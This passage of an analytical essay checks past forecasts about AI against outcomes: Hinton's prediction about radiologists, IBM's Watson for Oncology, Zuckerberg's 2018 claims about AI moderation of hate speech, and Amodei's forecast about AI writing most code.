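| October 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, researcher | Stop training radiologists | Advice | Hospitals train more | Cannot be scored (not a forecast) | None |
| 2017 | Ginni Rometty, IBM | Watson trained by the end of 2017 on cancers that make up 80% of cases | Capability | IBM added cancers, but the product failed | Cannot be scored (no standard of accuracy) | None |
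| 2017 | Vinod Khosla | Radiologists obsolete within five years | Displacement | A shortage | Wrong | More than 1.8 |
| 2019 | Vinod Khosla | Any radiologist still practising in ten years "will be killing patients every day" | Capability | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |

The stretch factors for Hinton use his five-year deadline, the one he called obvious. His ten-year fallback also passed in October 2026, so using it instead would not change the verdicts.

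### How well AI reads scans

AI quickly caught up with radiologists at detecting single findings. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists at detecting hundreds of diseases in benchmark tests. If Hinton meant only that AI would beat radiologists at some reading tasks, his forecast came true years early.

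Benchmark results can be misleading, however. Developers often leave out blurred images and cases on which experts disagree, so the test scans are easier than those in a hospital. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they create bright streaks in the image.

Breast screening had already shown that software could help doctors in trials but not in clinics. American regulators approved software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors who used it outperformed those who didn't. Researchers then studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

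Newer software has done much better. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

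The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial tested whether screening with AI was not much worse, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI met this standard because the upper end was below 1.20. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance, since the interval includes 1.

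In the trial, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier analyses of the trial had found that AI reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

This is strong evidence that AI can do the job of a second reader. It does not show that AI reads better than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

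Breast screening is also a single task, whereas a radiologist may see a broken wrist, a stroke and a rare bone tumour in one day. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general AI models on 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within about two months, Google's new model got more than half of the cases right, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

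The same laboratory built a harder version in 2026, with 200 cases, and tested 16 models on it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. The remaining gap was therefore mostly due to radiologists being better at knowing when to be unsure, which matters a great deal if no doctor will check the answer.

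Specialised models are also becoming broader. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presents Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million brain-imaging studies. It interprets whole examinations, writes reports and compares a patient's scans over time, and it outperformed leading general models at diagnosis. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (新智元, September 2026) reported that *Science* had published work on a Chinese system, and called the system the first expert-level AI for general imaging.

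The fairest test of Hinton's broader claim would compare AI working alone with radiologists on a hospital's ordinary mix of scans. The RadLE cases were chosen to be hard and leave out routine scans, on which AI may already match radiologists. But Hinton said "better than radiologists" without limiting it to easy cases, and radiologists still did better than AI on hard ones in 2026. On this reading, his forecast has been wrong so far, but it could soon come true, later than he predicted, if AI keeps improving at its recent rate.

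### Radiologists are in short supply

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, attributes this figure to the economist Christoph Herpfer and reports that employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Of those, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

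Hospitals that use a lot of AI have also hired more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had about 260 in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, when it was using over 250 AI models in radiology, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

Official forecasters expect the growth to continue. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN article, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% more radiology jobs in 2034 than in 2024, compared with 3% for all occupations. Knowable Magazine gives a projection of at least 26% more radiologists over three decades. Both figures are forecasts, and a sharp improvement in AI could make them wrong.

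These numbers show that Hinton's and Khosla's forecasts of displacement were wrong, but not that AI created the jobs. The American population has aged and more people have health insurance, so demand might have outgrown the supply of radiologists even without AI.

Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the present shortage of radiologists. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to Mousa. If the usual intake was nearer 1,100, five years without trainees would have meant about 5,500 fewer new radiologists. Training takes five or six years, so most of them would otherwise have started work in the 2020s.

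### Why better reading did not cut jobs

A job is a set of tasks, and reading scans is only one of the tasks in a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, supervise it, discuss results with other doctors and teach. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

If AI halved the time needed to read each scan and changed nothing else, the total work per scan would fall by 18%, so the same staff could handle about 22% more scans (1/0.82). If AI did all the reading, they could handle 56% more (1/0.64). These figures assume that the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, which is not quite true of teaching.

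Demand can absorb gains of that size. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Demand also grew earlier, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa describes a Vancouver hospital where productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Waiting times for results fell by about half in the departments that switched, doctors ordered more scans, and no radiologists lost their jobs. American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008.

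Most AI tools also cover only a small part of a radiologist's reading. A typical model detects one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens for a normal day. About 60% of the models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. This obstacle is shrinking as models like Neuro-VL interpret whole examinations. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a similar system from Aidoc that drafts complete reports and is still being studied.

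Payment and liability rules would keep a doctor involved even if the software were ready. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, because one software fault could harm thousands of patients.

These rules have certainly slowed adoption, but they may not fully explain why Hinton's forecast failed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI is not ready to replace them at any meaningful scale. Regulators do allow medical AI to work alone when a company can show that it is safe, as they have with IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from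 diabetes. IDx-DR accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, it must reject poor photographs, and its maker promises to pay for damages if it makes a mistake. No company has yet shown that it can offer anything similar for the full range of scans.

Some people saw the flaw in Hinton's forecast early. In a talk described in AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology*, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital answered Hinton by pointing out that interpreting images is only one of a radiologist's responsibilities. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, replied nearly a decade ago that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. Such replacement has not happened on a large scale either. By one estimate, only 48% of radiologists were using AI in 2024, and the rest still had plenty of work.

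### How iKang cut its radiologists from 400 to 160

iKang, a Chinese health check-up company with more than 150 branches, did reduce its number of radiologists after introducing AI. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) describe the change in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*. Each branch used to have two or three radiologists to read its scans. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and extended it to every branch in 2025. The AI now reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then checks the marks, reads the rest of the scan and makes the final judgment.

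iKang estimates that this halved reading time. The company also moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres, so a radiologist in Xi'an can now read scans from smaller cities. It kept mainly experienced radiologists with good records, raised their pay and began checking samples of their work. The number of radiologists fell from about 400 to 160 while the company continued to read up to 8 million images a year.

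AI probably did not cause the whole reduction. At 8 million images a year, each radiologist went from reading about 20,000 to about 50,000, or 2.5 times as many. Halving the reading time would only double the original number to about 40,000, which would leave 200 radiologists. The other 40 jobs presumably went because large centres waste less time between scans and because iKang kept its better readers. But the company could hardly have centralised the work as much as it did without the time AI saved.

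iKang mostly lacked the conditions that protected American radiologists. Reading scans was nearly the whole job for its radiologists, since a general physician combined the results and wrote the final report. Employers buy most of the check-ups, usually one per worker each year, so faster reading does not lead to many more scans. And because a doctor still makes every final judgment, the company did not have to wait for permission to use autonomous AI.

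The evidence comes from one company's own figures, without a control group, and does not show whether the other 240 radiologists left the profession. Gong and colleagues report that accuracy improved and that complaints fell by about half, though from a small number. Even so, the case seriously weakens the argument that American radiology proves AI never eliminates jobs. A reader commenting on Mousa's article suggests that the same could happen elsewhere, because many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans.

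### Hinton's second thoughts

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. These qualifications are fair for his claim about what AI could do, but they do not justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because radiologists do much more than analyse images.

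Hinton was more candid in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He called the forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. He had also not foreseen that cheaper reading would lead to more scans.

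Hinton now says his timing was off by a factor of two or three, according to summaries of his interviews by Stellar Moments and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. That stretch factor would move his five-year deadline to between 2026 and 2031. He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He has not given a clear date for that forecast, so nobody can score it.

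### Watson for Oncology

IBM's attempt to automate cancer care went much worse than the effort to automate radiology. Its Watson system became famous in 2011 for winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, and Rometty later called health care IBM's "moonshot". Watson for Oncology was supposed to give any hospital the advice of a leading cancer centre. It took the details of a patient's case and sorted the possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid, with research to support each choice.

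Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained Watson largely on invented cases, so it learned which treatments they preferred rather than which had worked best for large numbers of real patients. Early studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. At one Indian hospital, it agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. High agreement is reassuring, but it cannot show that patients do better, and a hospital gains little from software that recommends what its doctors would have chosen anyway.

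In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that Watson for Oncology had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already stalled after costing about $62 million. IBM eventually stopped selling Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business to an investment firm.

Rometty's forecast was about how many cancers Watson would be trained to cover. IBM made progress towards that target, extending Watson to about a dozen cancers, but this was little evidence of success because the forecast included no standard for Watson's advice, which was the part that needed judgment.

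### AI that diagnoses and prescribes

Today's AI is far better at diagnosis than Watson was. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a system simulating a panel of experts was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. General physicians would normally send many such patients to a specialist, so the comparison exaggerates the system's advantage over medicine as a whole. The Decoder reports that another system, AMIE, has matched general practitioners in simulated consultations.

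Utah has begun letting AI make some prescribing decisions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

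The pilots deploy AI on a small scale, for a tiny part of what doctors do. They are still a real change from radiology, where American doctors must sign off on almost everything the AI finds. Once the Nolla pilot reaches its last stage, most of its patients will get a prescription that no doctor has seen.

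## Did AI learn to moderate online speech when Mark Zuckerberg said it would?

Online moderators never had the legal protection that American radiologists have, since Facebook needs no regulator's permission in the United States to let software delete a post. Their work is hard to automate mainly because the meaning of a post depends on its context. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now called Meta), made two forecasts about when AI would be able to handle this. The more cautious one runs until April 2028 and will probably come true. The bolder one was for the end of 2019, and it came true only on a measure that leaves out the posts Facebook never removed.

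### The two forecasts of 2018

On 10 April 2018, Zuckerberg told the US Senate he was "optimistic" that "over a five-to-10-year period" AI tools would grasp "some of the linguistic nuances" of different types of content and flag it more accurately, Quartz reported. He added that the error rate would stay higher than he liked until Facebook had automated the work. The period he gave runs from April 2023 to April 2028.

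Zuckerberg's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and it was heavily hedged. "Some of" sets a low bar, and a tool that only flags posts can leave the decision to a person. The legal scholar Douek (2018) noticed the hedge about flagging at the time, in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan*. Zuckerberg did not forecast that moderators would lose their jobs. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he said that about 15,000 people worked on security and content review, and that there would be more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

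Douek doubted the forecast. A few months earlier, representatives of the big platforms had told a conference that they still needed people to judge the context of a post. Douek also argued that deciding what counts as hate speech takes a value judgment, which someone must make even if software then applies it. That is a good objection to leaving the whole problem to AI, but the forecast can still be tested, because once a company has written its rules, a grader can check whether software applies them as well as trained people do.

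Zuckerberg made the second forecast on 15 November 2018, in a note about how Facebook governed content. He expected that by the end of 2019 the company would have trained its systems to "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content". According to a copy of the note published by the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport (2020), Facebook's systems already found 96% of the nudity it took down before anyone reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech it took down. Zuckerberg also admitted that, for some types of content, human reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten.

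This forecast covered thirteen and a half months, a much shorter period than Zuckerberg had given the Senate. But the two statements are compatible, because software can find many hateful posts by their obvious slurs without understanding subtler posts.

### Why 97% and 5% can both be true

The November forecast can look like a success or a failure depending on the measure. The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that the company found before a user reported them. The definition in Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) covers only content the company acted on, so it leaves out hateful posts that nobody removes.

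Prevalence is the share of all views that are of posts that break Facebook's rules. Facebook estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of the content people have seen, according to the company's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). Prevalence includes posts that the software missed, but it also depends on how often the site shows those posts and how much harmless content people view.

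A third measure is the share of views of violating content that removals prevent. It comes closest to what most people would think detecting "the vast majority" of hate speech means. Facebook estimated this share internally but did not publish the estimate.

Suppose users of a hypothetical site write 2,000 hateful posts in a week, and each would get 100 views if it stayed up. The site removes 100 of them almost immediately. Its software found 97 of those and users reported the other three, so the proactive rate is 97%. But the site has prevented only 10,000 of 200,000 hateful views, or 5%. If posts of all kinds get 200 million views that week, the remaining 190,000 hateful views give a prevalence of 0.095%.

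The site can now improve its published figures without getting better at finding hate speech:

| Invented week | Proactive rate | Share of hateful views removed | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 97% | 5% | 0.095% |
| The site shows every hateful post half as often | 97% | 5% | 0.048% |
| The site makes reporting harder, so the three reported posts stay up | 100% | 4.85% | 0.095% |

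The second row is a real improvement for users, who see half as much hate speech. In the third row, the proactive rate reaches 100% because the site has become slightly worse at removing hateful posts.

### The leaked documents of 2021

Facebook did well on the proactive rate. Around the deadline, its software was finding 80% of the hate speech the company removed, according to The Express Tribune, whereas two years earlier users had reported nearly all of it. In Facebook's *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript* (2019), Guy Rosen, the company's head of integrity, said that AI sometimes found content before anyone had seen it. The proactive rate for hate speech later passed 97%.

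In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), the documents show that in March 2021 the posts removed by AI accounted for 3% to 5% of views of hate speech, up from about 2% in 2019, the year of the deadline. For violence and incitement, the share in March 2021 was 0.6%. Facebook estimated these shares by running its AI tools on a sample of posts, having human moderators check the results, and calculating how much the tools missed across the platform.

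A senior engineer wrote in 2019 that Facebook had no model able to catch "even a majority of integrity harms", especially on sensitive subjects, and might never have one. The engineer thought it would be very hard to catch more than 10% to 20% of them in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. Another employee calculated that if Facebook misses 95% of violations, a group that is removed after five strikes can commit about 100 violations first (5/0.05).

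The tools did worse still in languages that Facebook had neglected. Facebook lacked a list of slurs for Afghanistan's languages and estimated that it caught 0.23% of the hate speech there. The AI also made mistakes with video, such as labelling a mass shooter's livestream as a paintball game.

Facebook also made it harder for users to report posts in about 2019 (third row of the table). Ars Technica points out that this gave the software more time to find a post before a user reported it. Some of the rise to 80% may therefore have come from fewer reports. Saving money was a plausible motive, since three-quarters of the $104 million that Facebook spent on human moderators in 2019 went on answering user reports.

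Facebook replied that its critics were using the wrong measure. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, said that hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, or five in every 10,000, after falling by almost half over the previous three quarters. Rosen argued that removal was only one of the company's tools. If the software flagged a post as possibly hateful but with too little confidence for automatic removal, Facebook could show the post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Automatic removal required high confidence because many posts that look hateful come from people condemning hate speech or describing their experience of it.

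This is a good defence of Facebook's efforts as a whole, but a weaker defence of the forecast. Prevalence kept falling, to 0.03% in the third quarter of 2021 (Rosen, 2021, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*). But according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021), the early part of the fall came mainly from changes to how News Feed ranked posts. AI deserves some of the credit for that, since the ranking uses an estimate of how likely each post is to break the rules. The ranking also uses other signals, such as which posts people hide, so a fall in prevalence does not show what share of hate speech the software recognised.

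A small percentage can also represent a large amount of hate speech. Facebook's first published figure for the prevalence of hate speech was 0.10% to 0.11%, for the summer of 2020. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that this could mean 10 billion views of hate speech a week, Fortune (2020) reported.

Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but journalists still misread it. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI removed more than 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous. The figure was the share of removed hate speech that Facebook had found before users reported it.

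### When the moderators went home

If caution kept removals low, Facebook could have let its software remove more posts. The spring of 2020 gave some idea of what would have happened. In March, as COVID-19 spread, Facebook and YouTube sent most of their moderators home and relied more on software.

Facebook's figures from this period are of little use for measuring mistakes. The company had so few reviewers that it could not always let people appeal, and Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company did not count complaints as appeals when no review was available.

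YouTube kept its appeals open. According to its transparency report, it removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of these removals, and YouTube restored about half of those videos. In the previous quarter, uploaders had appealed about 166,000 removals, and YouTube had restored about a quarter of the videos. The number of videos restored on appeal therefore roughly quadrupled, while the number removed nearly doubled.

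This does not mean that half of all removals were mistakes, because uploaders appealed against only about 3% of them. They presumably appealed against the removals they thought most unfair, though others with a good case may not have bothered. YouTube had also chosen to remove more borderline videos while it was short of reviewers, and its figures cover removals under all its rules, including those on spam and child safety. Even so, the software could not replace the missing moderators without a large increase in wrongful removals. In September 2020 YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human moderators.

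### Language models take over half the reviews

Facebook's software got better at telling hate speech from harmless posts over the next two years. The company took action on 10.6 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2022, down from 13.5 million in the second quarter. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) credits the fall to more accurate AI and gives jokes between friends as an example of posts the company wanted to stop removing.

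Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, seemed likely to bring a bigger improvement. An older classifier learns to recognise posts that resemble labelled examples, so it can struggle with satire or new slang. A language model learns how people use words from a vast range of text, and it can apply a written rule to a post unlike any of its examples. In May 2025 Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2025).

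In March 2026 Meta announced it would move most of this work to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages, and could adapt to regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. In early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta gave no test result for hate speech. People would still decide the most serious matters, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

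The change then happened quickly. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the target at more than 90%. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presented this as a forecast about jobs, but the figure was for review tasks. Meta has not announced whether it is on track to meet the target.

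Jobs are disappearing too, though nobody has published a total. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, Meta had relied on thousands of contractors, and those whose contracts it does not renew are the first to lose their jobs. According to the Financial Times, insiders said the main purpose of the change was to save billions of dollars for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality.

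Meta's evidence was a set of tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and Meta did not publish the rates behind them. If reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong. That would be a useful gain at far lower cost, but millions of people would still get a wrong decision.

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that it should have left alone. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, so users found it harder to get a mistake corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta rejected the criticism and repeated the test figures.

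Both sides could be right, because the models could make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but more in some languages. Suppose human reviewers are equally accurate in every language and 80% of decisions concern a few major ones. If the models made 30% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in those languages and 55% more in all the others, they would still make 13% fewer overall (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.87). The employees gave no error rates, and some may fear for their jobs. But they see individual cases that don't show up in Meta's averages, and their complaint about other languages fits what the company's own documents showed in 2021.

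Meta's public figures slightly support its side. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company estimates it by having people check a sample. In the third quarter of 2025 it was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were mistaken therefore fell by more than a third while language models were taking over. But Meta was also using automated removal more selectively in this period, which would raise precision even if the software had not improved.

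### Meta changed the rules

Comparisons across the whole period are also difficult because Meta changed what it was trying to remove. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025 to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. A post that broke the rules when Zuckerberg spoke in 2018 may now be allowed, so the software can appear to improve because it no longer has to catch that post.

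Meta also stopped searching for most hateful posts and began relying on users to report them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. It kept proactive enforcement for the most serious categories, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For hate speech, the company has largely abandoned the aim behind the November 2018 forecast. That makes a late success unlikely, though it does not excuse the forecast, whose deadline had passed five years before the change.

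The effect on users is disputed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that threats and abuse against American politicians jumped after the change. Meta answered that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Abuse of politicians is a small part of what people see on Facebook, so it could rise sharply without changing the overall figure. Meta also measures prevalence against its current rules, which are narrower than the old ones.

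Future prevalence figures will be even harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI to measure prevalence. If the models that measure hate speech fail to recognize the same code words as the models that remove it, the figures will not count the posts that both miss.

### The scores, and what would settle the open one

Each forecast supports two readings:

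| Made | Reading | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | AI tools can follow some nuances of hate speech and flag posts, within five to ten years | Capability | Language models can do this | On time | 0.8 or less |
| April 2018 | AI tools judge hate speech at least as accurately as trained reviewers, within five to ten years | Capability | Fewer mistakes on average across Meta's rules, but no published result for hate speech | Still open | None yet |
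| November 2018 | Software finds the vast majority of the posts that Facebook removes, by the end of 2019 | Deployment | 80% for hate speech, more for nudity and terrorism | On time | About 1 |
| November 2018 | Software finds the vast majority of the problematic posts on Facebook, by the end of 2019 | Deployment | AI removals covered about 2% of hate speech views in 2019 and 3% to 5% in 2021 | Wrong | More than 2.0 |

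The first reading of the April forecast follows Zuckerberg's words closely but is easy to satisfy. The second is closer to what the senators wanted to know and to his own complaint about the error rate, so "still open" is the better single verdict. The stretch factor in the first row is based on the ten-year deadline and Meta's March 2026 announcement, although language models could probably do this somewhat earlier.

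The single verdict on the November forecast should be "wrong". Zuckerberg wrote of "problematic content", which includes posts that Facebook never removed, although he may well have had the proactive rate in mind, since he used it to describe Facebook's progress in the same note. His best defence is that "problematic content" also covers spam and fake accounts, which software catches in enormous numbers. That could make the forecast right about all content taken together, but not about speech that needs judgment. The stretch factor runs only to March 2021 because Facebook has not published a comparable estimate since.

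To settle the April forecast, someone would have to give Meta's AI and its trained reviewers the same posts and the same written rules. The posts should be a random sample of what people see and report, with extra examples of satire, quoted slurs and coded insults, and should come from many languages, including some with few speakers online. Experts who did not know which decisions came from the AI would then decide the right answer for each post. The forecast would be correct if the AI made no more mistakes than the reviewers, both on average and in most of the languages, counting both hateful posts left up and harmless ones taken down.

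Outside groups have not yet done anything like this. In early 2026 the ADL reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram, which removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). The result is grounds for serious criticism of Instagram's enforcement, but it cannot show whether the AI misunderstood the posts, a person made the decisions, or Meta's rules now allow some of the material. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, may be better able to get the evidence needed. It has been collecting public comments on language models in moderation, including CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

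It seems very likely that AI will beat Meta's reviewers in the major languages by April 2028, since the reviewers are far from perfect and language models are improving quickly. Success in most smaller languages is less certain, because the models have less text to learn from and Meta has fewer experts to notice the models' mistakes. If Meta publishes only averages, the stricter reading of Zuckerberg's forecast can't be scored.

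## Did AI take over programming as fast as lab leaders said?

AI can learn to write code more easily than it can learn to interpret a hateful post, because a machine can often check a program by running it. AI has also advanced much faster in programming than it did in driving or hospital work. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the AI company Anthropic, but most executives who forecast this change had expected it sooner.

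The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

Amodei also said that programmers would still specify what a program was for and make the overall design decisions, and that their productivity would rise as long as AI was bad at some parts of the job. He thought AI would eventually take over those parts too, but gave no date (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). The forecast was therefore about who writes code, but many people took it to mean that programmers would lose their jobs. Six months later Amodei complained that they thought it had failed "because we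 didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In Amodei's forecast, "the code" could mean all the code in the world, the code at Anthropic, or the code on some of Anthropic's teams. The first reading is the most natural because he was talking about programming in general.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in October 2025, used the more generous second reading. Greenblatt mainly counted merged code, meaning lines that engineers had added to a shared program used by colleagues or customers. He left out code that AI models produce during their own training and most single-use scripts. Code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand still counted toward AI's share.

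Greenblatt estimated from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees that AI was writing about half of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company-wide figure would have been closer to 90% than 50% if it had included every script that was at all useful.

Amodei had recently told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated the first answer, and Greenblatt considered Amodei more to blame than the journalists because Amodei had not clearly withdrawn it.

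Amodei's forecast of "three to six months" suggests that he saw an even chance of the event happening within about 4.5 months and a chance of about 65% of it happening within six. Greenblatt expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which is 2 to 3.3 times the 4.5-month median and 1.5 to 2.5 times the six-month deadline.

Greenblatt had expected Amodei to be wrong, and thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit on a logarithmic score, which means giving a little over twice as much probability to what happened. For example, if Amodei gave a 35% chance to missing the deadline, Greenblatt would have given it a little over 70%.

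### Anthropic's figures for 2026

AI's share of Anthropic's code kept rising, but people at the company gave different figures for it. In January 2026 it was "pretty much 100%", according to Boris Cherny, who heads the coding agent Claude Code, an AI program that can edit files, run the result and fix its own errors. A spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

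The most careful figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, so it was still very small when Amodei made his forecast, and it passed 80% within about 14 months. A forecast of little change would have been far more wrong than Amodei's.

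The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share of the code as Amodei meant it. Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include files generated by ordinary software. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, people wrote 9 and ordinary software generated 9, Claude's share of the lines written by Claude or people would be 82 out of 91, or 90%.

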